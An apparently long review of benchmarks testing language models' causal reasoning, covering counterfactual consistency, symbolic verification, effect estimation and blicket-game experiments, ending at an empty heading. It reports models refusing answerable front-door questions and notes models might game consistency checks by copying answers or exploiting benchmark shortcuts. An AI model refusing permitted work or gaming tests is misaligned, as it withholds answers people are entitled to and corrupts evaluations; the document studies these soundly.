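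Of the seven models, only OpenAI's o1 was valid and consistent. GPT-4o came close to being classed as valid but inconsistent when its prompt included two worked examples. On average, over 95% of its products were accurate, but none of its direct estimates for the whole path were. GPT-4o without the examples was invalid and inconsistent, as were Phi-3-Mini and the four Llama models. The prompt's instruction to be as concise as possible may have hurt GPT-4o more than o1, since o1 reasons before it answers anyway.

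For most models, the average relative error rose steadily with the number of guests between cause and effect. The error of GPT-4o with worked examples rose less steadily, but it was more than ten times as high with six guests in between as with three. Only o1's errors didn't grow with the complexity of the path.

Part of this increase comes from how the researchers measured error. Yasmin's mood depends on Xinyu's only if all seven other guests, including Yasmin, get too few candies, because any one of them with enough would make Yasmin happy anyway. If every number from one to ten is equally likely, this happens at 2.8% of parties (0.6⁷). An estimate may differ from the true value by up to a tenth of that value, so three misjudged parties in 1,000 could put it outside the limit. For the link from Celine to Daphne, the true value would be 60%, so it would take about 60. A model that made mistakes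 at a constant rate would therefore seem to get worse on longer paths.

This probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's increase, because on the same assumption the true value is only 4.6 times smaller with six guests in between than with three. GPT-4o also made real errors in following the chain. In one answer it stated twice that Celine was happy, which is enough to make Daphne happy, but still concluded that Daphne wasn't. Some weaker models made mistakes with the numbers themselves. For example, Llama 2 wrote that Celine was unhappy because she wanted at least seven candies "but got only 10".

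The newest model with published scores on this task seems to be o1, from 2024. Since o1 passes, this version can't distinguish between stronger models. The project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* provides a program that generates larger problems, including some in the style of clinical notes, and recommends harder graphs for newer reasoning models.

### Estimating the probabilities from a model's answers

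In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) proposed calculating these probabilities from yes-or-no answers. They asked GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were divisible by 6, then asked again, telling the models to suppose that the number was divisible by 3.

For the numbers from 1 to 400, the true probability of necessity is 1, because a number divisible by 6 would not be if it weren't divisible by 3. The probability of sufficiency is 0.5, because half the numbers that aren't divisible by 3 are even, and only those would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers implied probabilities of 0.984 and 0.505. In a smaller test with the numbers up to 50, GPT-3.5 made almost no mistakes on the ordinary questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong, a weakness that the ordinary questions alone would not have revealed.

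Divisibility by 3 doesn't cause anything, so the puzzle tests whether a model can reason from a supposition that may be false. Counterfactual reasoning requires this ability, but the puzzle doesn't involve confounding. Comparing overall probabilities can also hide errors, because a wrong yes for one number can cancel a wrong no for another. Maasch and colleagues use the same approach, so their estimates can hide errors in the same way, although their additional comparison between the links and the whole makes errors harder to miss.

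In another of González and Nori's puzzles, the question is whether the sum of three whole numbers is even. Changing the first number from odd to even always changes the answer, but sometimes from no to yes and sometimes from yes to no. This violates the monotonicity that their formula for the probability of necessity assumes, so the formula would give 0 for this puzzle when the true value is 1.

### Undoing a change

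Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, tested consistency differently, by having six small open models answer a question, change it, answer the new version, undo the change and answer again. For example, three boxes of four pens hold 12 pens. Changing the question to five boxes makes the answer 20, and changing it back to three should make it 12 again. A model is consistent if its first and last answers match, even if both are wrong.

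Most of the models were accurate more often than consistent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but they were generally consistent more often than accurate on CruxEval, which is about short computer programs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised many GSM8K answers and so could be right without causal reasoning.

Errors in the changed questions are a simpler explanation for some of the inconsistency. The models wrote these questions themselves, and in the printed failures they often didn't restore the original question properly. The test therefore also measures how well a model writes questions.

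A model can also pass without any counterfactual reasoning. If it wrongly answered 25 for five boxes, it could still return to 12, because the restored question contains everything it needs. The last answer therefore doesn't depend on getting the middle one right, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does. The model could even copy its first answer, which is normally still visible, and Lin and colleagues warn that models may learn to do this when training rewards them for matching answers. Asking for the last answer in a separate conversation would prevent copying, but it wouldn't check the middle answer.

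The method is more convincing as a way to improve answers. When the researchers resampled until the first and last answers agreed, accuracy rose for most models on GSM8K problems with an added condition. On altered CruxEval problems, resampling helped the Llama models but made others worse.

### Recognising equivalent expressions

An examiner can also check the derivation itself, but a correct derivation can take many forms. In the treatment example, severity is the only confounder. Among patients of equal severity, the recovery rate under intervention is therefore the same as the observed rate:

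P(recovery | do(treatment), severity) = P(recovery | treatment, severity)

If the answer key contains one of these expressions and a model writes the other, a program that compares the text will mark the model's answer wrong. A measure of word overlap would make the opposite error by rating P(recovery | do(treatment)) and P(recovery | treatment) as nearly identical, although their values are 70% and 58%.

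He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to solve this. It takes a causal graph and two expressions, and tries to turn one into the other using the ordinary rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus. The do-calculus has three rules:

1. Add or remove an observation that makes no difference to the outcome, given what else is known.
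2. Exchange an intervention for an observation if nothing confounds that variable with the outcome, given what else is known.
3. Add or remove an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

The program uses d-separation in altered versions of the graph to check whether a rule applies. It tries every permitted step from the starting expression, then every step from the results, and so on until it reaches the target or a limit. In the equation above, rule 2 justifies the exchange because conditioning on severity blocks the only path that could confound treatment with recovery. Without severity in the expression, that path is open and the rule doesn't apply.

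He and colleagues had four small models write formal expressions for CLadder questions, then marked the expressions in three ways. The table gives the percentage marked correct.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma-7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Exact matching missed more than a third of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It approved only 66% of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's answers, although 88% matched the key exactly, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the exact matches.

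The check depends on having the right graph, but He and colleagues allow the model to supply it. If a model leaves out the arrow from severity to treatment, then in its graph the observed recovery rate equals the rate under intervention, and a faulty derivation could pass. He and colleagues also limit DoVerifier's language to single conditional probabilities, so it doesn't cover sums such as the adjustment formula. CLadder's graphs are so small that the strongest models already score near the maximum, which leaves few hidden correct answers to find.

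Some questions have several correct answers that aren't equivalent expressions. Suppose severity determines which ward a patient goes to, and the ward alone determines the treatment. An analyst can remove the confounding by adjusting for severity, for the ward or for both. A grader using an answer key that lists only severity would mark the other two answers wrong.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also undermines the common practice of asking a model several times and taking the most frequent answer. If 60% of the replies are valid but split equally among four answers, each gets 15%, and a single wrong answer with 40% wins. The paper's program, CALVER, instead checks each reply against the causal graph. On 126 questions with several valid answers, it chose a valid one 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting and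 for a language-model judge. The grading program applied the same validity rule as CALVER, so the comparison favours CALVER. The result shows that models often produce a valid answer that voting discards, but not that models can identify which answer is valid.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A valid derivation is better evidence of causal inference than a yes alone, but only if the model used it to reach its answer. A model could reach the answer by a shortcut and write a valid derivation alongside it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to this problem, treating a step as necessary if the model wouldn't have reached the right answer without it.

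Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested individual reasoning steps by intervening inside the model. Each task was a chain of two to six lookups among invented names, using facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to write down each intermediate name before its answer.

For each step, the researchers ran the model again with one fact changed so that it wrote a different name. They saved the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each word, at the place where it wrote that name. They then inserted them at the same step of the original run without changing the visible text. The prompt contained the facts needed to continue from the substituted name, so they knew what the new answer should be. They counted a step as load-bearing only if the model switched to exactly that answer.

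In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 76.9% of the steps were load-bearing. Inserting the same activations at a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. The more common test, which edits the written name and lets the model continue, produced it 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the written steps matter. The gap between the two tests was largest on the easiest tasks, at 20 points with two lookups, compared with 7 points with six.

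That conclusion may be too strong, because inserting activations is an imperfect way to replace a step. The researchers inserted them one layer at a time, so later words could still draw on the original name through earlier layers. Even when they replaced the underlying fact in the prompt, which ought to change the answer almost every time, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. Some of the gap between 76.9% and 88.2% may therefore come from steps that the model used but the method failed to replace.

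The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, and the share of steps that its answers depended on fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. Editing the text still gave higher figures throughout. The drop suggests that written reasoning can become less informative as a problem gets harder for a model, although Qwen3-4B's share stayed between 75% and 79%.

Both models are small and belong to the same family, and looking up names is much simpler than adjusting for a confounder. The researchers also kept only runs that gave a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 tasks for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. So the percentages may not apply to larger models or to causal problems.

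A step that the model relies on can also be wrong. A model that writes "treated patients recover less often, so the treatment is harmful" may well be using that faulty inference to reach its answer. Before trusting an answer because of its derivation, an examiner needs to know both that the derivation is valid and that the model relied on it.

Researchers could test both on Corr2Cause, where a program can check the graph a model writes. Sun and colleagues' graph substitution already covers part of this, but they edited the text and hid the original correlations, so the model had little other information to use. Inserting the activations for a different graph while leaving the correlations visible would show whether the model still relies on its written graph when it could work out the answer from the correlations.

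## Estimating causal effects from data

Most of the tests so far give the model the information it needs, such as a causal graph and exact probabilities. A hospital analyst has only a spreadsheet of patient records and some idea of how doctors chose who got the treatment. The analyst has to decide whether the records can answer the causal question (identification), then calculate an answer from a limited number of noisy records (estimation).

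Choosing a research design and coding the analysis are different skills. An analyst may know to adjust for severity but make a coding mistake, or write flawless code for a comparison that doesn't measure the effect. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, argue for scoring the two skills separately, because a test that checks only the final number can't distinguish a coding mistake from a wrong design. A wrong design can also pass such a test if it happens to give roughly the right number.

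When nobody has recorded the confounder, front-door adjustment or an instrumental variable can sometimes take the place of adjusting for it.

### Front-door adjustment

This version of the treatment example has the same 1,000 patients, but nobody recorded how ill they were. The treatment works only by making patients produce an antibody, and severity affects who produces it only by affecting who gets treated. Here are the patients, grouped by antibody instead of severity.

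| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | 300 | 204 (68%) | 100 | 92 (92%) |
| No antibody | 200 | 86 (43%) | 400 | 268 (67%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Nothing confounds the treatment with the antibody, so we can read the treatment's effect on the antibody from the table. The treatment raises the share of patients with the antibody from 20% to 60%. To estimate the antibody's effect on recovery, we compare patients with and without it separately in the treated and untreated groups. Within each group, patients with and without the antibody were equally ill on average. The antibody raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points in both groups. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 0.4 × 25 = 10 percentage points, the same result as adjusting for severity.

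The general formula is

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σₘ P(m | treatment) × Σₜ P(recovery | m, t) × P(t)

where m covers having and not having the antibody, and t covers being treated and untreated. The inner sum gives the recovery rate if everyone had the antibody (0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 92% = 80%) or if no one did (0.5 × 43% + 0.5 × 67% = 55%). With treatment, the recovery rate is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%, and without it 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% = 60%.

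The method breaks down if the treatment also helps in some other way, or if severity affects the antibody directly.

### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and has no common cause with the outcome. One of Sawarni and colleagues' examples comes from a study by Alexander Coppock and Donald Green of whether voting is habit-forming. The question is whether voting in a November 2007 election made people more likely to vote in a primary the following January. Voters and non-voters differ in many unrecorded ways, so the instrument is a mail campaign that encouraged randomly chosen households to vote in the November election.

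Suppose, using invented figures, that the letters raised turnout from 40% to 50% in November and from 31% to 34% in January. If the letters put nobody off voting in November, and affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, the extra three points in January must come from the 10% of people whom the letters persuaded. Voting in November therefore raised their chance of voting in January by 3/10, or 30 percentage points. In general, the estimate is the covariance of the instrument and the outcome divided by the covariance of the instrument and the treatment.

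The 30 points are a local average treatment effect, which applies only to people whose behaviour the instrument changed. Another 40% (habitual voters) would have voted in November with or without a letter, and 50% (habitual abstainers) would have stayed at home either way. Suppose that 60% of the habitual voters and 10% of the habitual abstainers voted in January. The data can't show what the habitual voters would have done in January if they had not voted in November, or what the habitual abstainers would have done if they had. The average effect across the whole population could therefore be anything from −18 to +72 points. Narrowing this range to one number requires a further assumption, such as that voting affects everyone equally.

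### How CausalDS builds a problem

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests identification and estimation on generated problems called scenes. A program builds each scene in five steps.

1. It picks a small causal graph, such as a confounder, an instrument or a front-door pattern, and sometimes attaches one or two more to make a larger graph.
2. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them. Automated checks look for missing or reversed arrows, and for names that suggest an arrow the graph doesn't have.
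3. The program chooses a rule and a chance element for each variable and generates a table of data from them.
4. In harder scenes, it replaces some columns with several noisy measurements of the same variable and keeps the true values for only a small share of the rows, down to 4%.
5. It writes questions and works out the answers from the hidden structural causal model, including whether the graph identifies the effect.

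The noisy measurements make an effect harder to estimate but never change whether it is identifiable.

In one scene, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and the soil's unmeasured permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. Because the subsidy is an instrument, an agent can use the table to estimate a local effect for farmers who would irrigate only with the subsidy, but the table isn't enough to determine the average effect over all farmers.

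The agents type commands in a computing environment with standard data-analysis software and no internet access. They can read the files, write programs and run them as often as they like. Each question starts a new conversation. Twelve models took each of two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published research. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with noisier data and more emphasis on identification.

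A program does all the grading. It marks questions with a fixed answer, such as the sign of an effect, as passed or failed. For numerical questions, the result depends on whether the effect is identifiable.

| | Agent gives a number | Agent declines to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect is identifiable | scored by size of error, outside the pass rate | fail |
| Effect is not identifiable | fail | pass |

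A good estimate therefore does nothing for a model's pass rate, while a needless refusal lowers it.

### Pass rates by type of problem

The models understood the stories well enough to draw the implied graph exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. They varied much more in what they could conclude from the graph. These are the pass rates on the hard exam, in percent, for six of the models, along with the average for all twelve.

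| Model | All tasks | Recorded confounder | Negative controls | Instrument | Front-door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.9 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 81.8 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5 | 100 | 97.4 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47.4 | 86.7 | 64.1 | 37.9 | 4.2 |
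| Average of twelve | 70.9 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 40.8 |

The models solve nearly all problems with a recorded confounder, scoring 95.3% on this exam and 94.8% on the realistic one. On problems that require instrumental variables, scores vary widely between models on both exams, ranging from 31.0% to 95.2% on the realistic one.

The front-door average of 40.8% doesn't mean models solved 40.8% of the 30 front-door tasks. Suppose an agent answers five fixed-answer questions correctly, estimates 15 effects well and refuses to estimate the other ten. The pass rate leaves out the 15 good estimates, so the agent scores 5 out of 15, or 33%, although it did well on 20 of the 30 tasks. The low scores do show that many agents refuse front-door questions they could answer.

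The negative-control scenes help explain the results for instruments. Like the instrument scenes, they have a hidden confounder and an effect that the graph doesn't identify, but they offer other variables related to the confounder instead of an instrument. Models usually responded correctly that they couldn't answer. They evidently treat a hidden confounder as a problem, and many of them treat an instrument as something that always solves it.

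A model would produce much the same pattern if it followed a simple rule of refusing whenever there is a hidden confounder, unless there is also an instrument. This rule gives the right answer for recorded confounders and negative controls, and the wrong answer for instruments and front-door graphs. Textbooks present instruments as the standard remedy for hidden confounding, so a model could have learned the rule from its training data and applied it without working out whether each graph allows the effect to be estimated. The better models must be doing something more, since GPT-6 Astra did well on all four types.

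### Claiming too much and refusing too much

Leban and colleagues categorized the wrong answers to questions graded pass or fail. In 59% of these answers, the model claimed that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, and in 19% it refused a question that could be answered from the data. Most of the rest gave an effect the wrong sign. Nearly all the false claims of identifiability involved an instrument or something resembling one, and the unnecessary refusals were concentrated in front-door problems.

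GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than five points apart on the hard exam as a whole, but their scores on individual problem types differed widely. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on instrument problems and 16.1% on front-door problems, while Gemini scored 30.3% and 61.1%. GPT-5.5 would more often fail to give a hospital an answer that its records support, while Gemini would more often give an unsupported one. Which mistake is worse depends on how the hospital uses the answer.

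GPT-6 Astra did well on both types of problem and Gemma 4 26B did badly on both, so the models differ in more than caution. If they differed only in caution, a model that did better on one type would do worse on the other.

The irrigation scene shows how models come to claim too much. Models had to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for, and could also answer that the effects were identifiable by some other method or not identifiable at all. Seven of the twelve models wrongly chose "identifiable by some other method" on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear, although the story doesn't say so. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument gives only a local effect, but abandoned the right answer because it guessed that the question came from a course with a simpler answer key.

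Some of these errors may come from disagreement about which assumptions are allowed. If irrigation had the same effect on every field, the instrument would identify the average effect, and economists often make assumptions of this kind. The printed question doesn't say whether a model may assume this. As with the unstated faithfulness assumption in Corr2Cause, it would be worth adding a sentence that forbids extra assumptions to see how many answers change. The official answer still seems right to me, because nothing in the story suggests that irrigation affects every field equally.

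The agent refuses unnecessarily because it notices the hidden common cause, concludes that the effect can't be identified and never tries the front-door formula. On one front-door problem about an indirect effect, GLM 5.3 refused on all three attempts, reasoning that a formula for mediation doesn't work when a confounder is hidden. That is true of the formula it considered, but the front-door method works even with a hidden confounder.

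### How accurate are the estimates?

A model can be good at identification and poor at estimation, or the reverse. On the hard exam's front-door problems, GLM 5.3 passed only 31.2% of the pass-or-fail tasks but tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the most accurate estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about twice as many, but its median error was more than four times GLM's. GLM may have benefited from refusing the problems it would have found hardest to estimate, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

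The same pattern is clearer when the confounders were recorded, because few models refused those problems. Pass rates were close to 100%, but median errors on the hard exam ranged from 0.108 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 1.647 for Gemma 4 26B. The error is the distance from the true effect divided by one plus the size of that effect.

The models also greatly understated the uncertainty in their estimates. They often had to give a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but across both exams their ranges contained it only 39% of the time. Even when the data had no added measurement noise, this rose only to 79%. Because of this overconfidence, GPT-6 Astra came fourth in the overall ranking on the hard exam despite having the highest pass rate.

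Leban and colleagues say that about three quarters of the misses were correct estimates with too narrow a range. That overstates how many estimates were correct, because the error measure allows large relative errors on small effects. In one front-door scene, the true effect was −0.121 and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed most of the effect, but its error under the formula was only 0.09, and anything up to 0.25 counts as acceptable. A model could answer zero for any effect smaller than a third and stay within that limit. Measurement noise in this scene had made the relationship the agents were estimating look weaker than it was, so widening the range would not have corrected the estimate.

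Agents rarely failed because they couldn't write code. Only about 5% of all failures, including inaccurate estimates, came from an agent that didn't produce a usable answer. To correct for the noise, agents needed the true values for some rows, and in 99.5% of the eight leading models' failed estimates, the agent had opened the file containing those values.

### Designs from published research

CausalReasoningBenchmark uses real data instead. It has 174 questions about 139 datasets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. A model gets the question, the data and a description of the variables. It must name the research design, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for, the kind of effect and any details specific to the design. It must then estimate the effect.

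Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 with reasoning and access to Python. It named the right design for 81.0% of the questions but got the full specification right for only 37.9%.

| Design | Questions | Right design | Everything right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
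| Adjustment for confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

Difference-in-differences compares how outcomes changed over time in a treated and an untreated group. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and those who barely lost. GPT-5.3 correctly answered the remaining question, which is about a randomised trial.

Some of the errors matter. A study of whether having sisters affects men's views on gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 chose ordinary adjustment and didn't identify the instrument. In 42 cases, it left out variables that the official answer adjusts for.

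Other errors are less serious than the 37.9% score suggests. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 described the effect at the cutoff as a local average treatment effect, as many economists do, but the term in the answer key is conditional average treatment effect. Another 24 errors come from a single textbook dataset about home visits to infants, where GPT-5.3 mistook an observational study for a randomised trial. Accepting these 52 answers would raise the score from 38% to 68%, if they had no other errors.

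GPT-5.3's estimates were better than its specifications. Its estimate fell within the official 95% range in 83.3% of cases. On the questions that call for adjustment, its median error was 4%, although it named the right design for only 40% of them. A benchmark that graded only the final number would have missed these design errors, which had little effect on the estimates for these datasets but could have a much larger effect on others.

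Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have several defensible designs and that their answer key contains only one. The estimates in the key also depend on choices that experts make differently, so a different estimate isn't necessarily wrong. In CausalDS, by contrast, the true effect is known exactly.

### Statistical traps, with and without code

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark built around common mistakes, such as overlooking Simpson's paradox or studying a biased selection of people. It covers 15 kinds of mistake, with five generated datasets and five questions for each. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

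Each model answered once by reading the raw data and once by writing code and interpreting the results. The table gives the percentage of available points each model earned.

| Model | All questions, no code | All questions, code | Hardest, no code | Hardest, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 17.8 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 21.7 |
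| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Code helped the stronger models, especially on the hardest questions, and hurt some of the weakest, whose programs often failed to run. Its effect also varied by type of trap. With code, o4-mini's score rose from 41% to 62% on confounding and selection bias but fell from 37% to 27% on working out which variable causes which. A program can calculate recovery rates within each group of patients, but only if the model writes it to group them. Even with code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest questions and 33% on the hardest.

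The marking may explain part of that drop. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates and 95% ranges, and the hardest doesn't mention them. If the marking scheme gives points for them at every level, a model could lose points for omitting something it wasn't asked for. GPT-4o did the marking, and its scores differed from those of three statisticians by an average of 11% of the available points, so differences of two or three points between average scores don't mean much.

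In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues gave models data showing that a drink was either good or bad for people's health, and presented each version under two names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial whenever it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful whenever it was named "UltraSugar". Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. Each model was right in two of the four cases, and none of them appears to have used the data.

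All these models are now outdated. Agents in CausalDS rarely fail to run their code, so CausalPitfalls would probably give very different results today. The hardest questions in CausalPitfalls would still be useful because they contain no hint about what to look for, whereas the stories in CausalDS mention the hidden confounder.

### Real studies or generated data?

Benchmarks built from real studies require a model to work out which variables could affect which from a description of the data, without a story that lists the causal arrows. CausalDS mostly doesn't test this. The disadvantage of using real studies is that they may be in the model's training data, a concern Leban and colleagues raise about benchmarks built from published work. A high score on such a benchmark could come from recalling a study's methods section.

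Remembering where a dataset came from can also lead a model to the wrong answer. The data on home visits come from the Infant Health and Development Program, which was a randomised trial, but the versions that researchers use to test causal methods usually leave out some of the treated families, so the two groups are no longer comparable. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled GPT-5.3, but the model may instead have recognised the programme and remembered its original design. Asking the same question with the variables renamed would help distinguish these explanations. One could test for reliance on memory across the whole benchmark by removing the data and most of the description, then checking whether the model still names the right instrument when asked for the research design.

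Published studies also supply few unanswerable test questions, because researchers rarely publish a paper to say that their data couldn't answer the question. In the real sources that Leban and colleagues used to set the mix of their realistic exam, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, so they had to choose the share of unanswerable questions themselves. If a benchmark were made from such sources, a model that never refused to answer would lose almost no points for it.

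Generated data avoid both problems but can introduce shortcuts, as CLadder's did. On the hard exam, the effect is never identifiable in plain instrument scenes and always identifiable in front-door scenes. A model that had learned to refuse in the first case and answer in the second would make the right decision about identification in all 52 of these tasks without any further analysis. Most of the tested models clearly hadn't learned this rule, since they tended to make mistakes that contradict it. But future models might learn it, because the code is public and can generate unlimited practice material.

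Adding scenes that look similar but have different answers would fix this. Some instrument questions could ask only about the people whom the instrument influenced, as the question about the voting study does, so that refusing would be wrong. Some front-door scenes could include an arrow from the hidden confounder to the mediator, so that the correct response is to refuse.

Neither benchmark lets an agent run an experiment, which a researcher would often do after concluding that the data can't answer the question.

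## Choosing interventions to find causes

Anyone who tests a causal question by experiment has to choose which experiment to run. Psychologists have long studied that choice with the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. The detector is a machine that lights up or plays music when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. The player tries objects alone and in combination to learn which ones are blickets and what rule the machine follows. Every trial is an intervention, and general knowledge helps little because nobody has read about these particular objects.

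### Which trial to run

Suppose a player knows that two of the objects A, B and C are blickets, but not which two, or whether one blicket is enough to turn the machine on or both are needed. That leaves six hypotheses, and the table shows what each predicts.

| Blickets and rule | A alone | B alone | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, any one | on | on | on | on |
| A and C, any one | on | off | on | on |
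| B and C, any one | off | on | on | on |
| A and B, both | off | off | on | off |
| A and C, both | off | off | off | on |
| B and C, both | off | off | off | off |

If the hypotheses are equally likely, the best trial is the one that comes closest to splitting them in half. Putting all three objects on the machine is useless because the machine would turn on under every hypothesis. Testing A alone splits the six hypotheses into groups of two and four, and so does testing any pair.

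Suppose the player tries A and nothing happens, which leaves the bottom four rows. Trying A and B together is a better next step than trying B alone, because A and B would turn the machine on in two of those rows and B in only one. Trying A and C then leaves a single row, whatever happened with A and B.

A player who starts with single objects can often identify an "any one" rule in two trials but needs three for a "both" rule. Starting with a pair reverses this, so neither rule is harder in itself. Neither is harder with more objects either. Testing objects one at a time reveals the blickets under an "any one" rule. Under a "both" rule, the player can put everything on the machine and leave out one object at a time, since the machine doesn't activate exactly when a blicket is missing.

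Players can also waste trials by repeating tests that their favourite hypothesis is certain to pass. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the game to study this confirmation bias in language models, with 45 turns alternating between guesses and tests.

### Adults and language models

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 102 adults and six language models a four-object version of the blicket game. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" in case anyone knew the original. Half the adults played under each of the two rules. Each model played 24 games per rule, four for each of the six possible pairs of nexioms. Players chose what to test and when to stop. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right objects and the right rule.

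| Player | Correct, "any one" | Correct, "both" | Average tests in successful "both" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

Everyone did worse under the "both" rule, and GPT-5 beat the average adult under each rule. GPT-5's 24 games are weaker evidence than they seem, because they repeat only six setups, and the model was run at a setting that makes its answers nearly the same each time. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models lag behind the "top" humans under the "both" rule, but they define top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

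The researchers measure exploration by how quickly the tests eliminate hypotheses. Four objects and two rules give 32 hypotheses if any number of objects can be nexioms. A test that cuts the list from 32 to 8 provides log₂(32/8) = 2 bits of information. Five tests would be enough if each one halved the list. Successful adults and GPT-5 used about twice that many under the "both" rule. The top six humans averaged 8.5 tests.

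Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests under the "both" rule and 6.4 under the "any one" rule. Those who succeeded under the "both" rule averaged 11.2, so those who failed must have averaged only about six, and many probably stopped too early. The order of the tests probably accounts for much of the difference between the rules, because the average adult began with single objects and moved gradually to pairs. Samiei and colleagues instead attribute the extra tests to the ambiguity of the "both" rule, since one success with two objects doesn't show that both were necessary, but leaving out one object would show whether they were.

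Knowing which rules are possible may matter too. The adults learned there were two candidate rules only after they had finished testing. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about both rules at the start, and it solved all the standard problems. They then changed the rule partway through a game, without mentioning the change in the instructions. Two additions to the prompt improved the model's accuracy in these games: a fixed sequence of stages (explore, combine, evaluate, verify) and a monitor that suggested new kinds of hypothesis. The stages accounted for 94% of the gain.

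### Is human performance the standard?

The machine's rule determines the right answer, so it is a better standard of competence than the average adult. A third of the adults failed under the "both" rule, and an assistant that made as many mistakes would be a poor choice for running experiments. GPT-5 is the only one of the six models that would pass if the average adult were the standard.

Human performance also depends on who takes the test and how. Earlier studies found that preschool children infer "both" rules more readily than adults when each group only watches someone else's trials. In the 2026 study, another 102 adults each watched a recording of one explorer's tests and results. Under the "both" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the explorers, although both groups had the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of other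 people's tests, and only 12% identified the right objects, perhaps because the mismatch confused them. The models chose their own tests in all 288 of their games, so the study can't show whether they also benefit from doing so.

The comparison with people is still useful because it shows that untrained adults can solve the task. But it is more informative to compare the player's answer with what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the tests the player ran. The player explored badly if several hypotheses still fit the results, and reasoned badly if only one fits but the player gives a different answer. Samiei and colleagues already track the number of remaining hypotheses, so they could sort every failure this way.

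### Drones with misleading records

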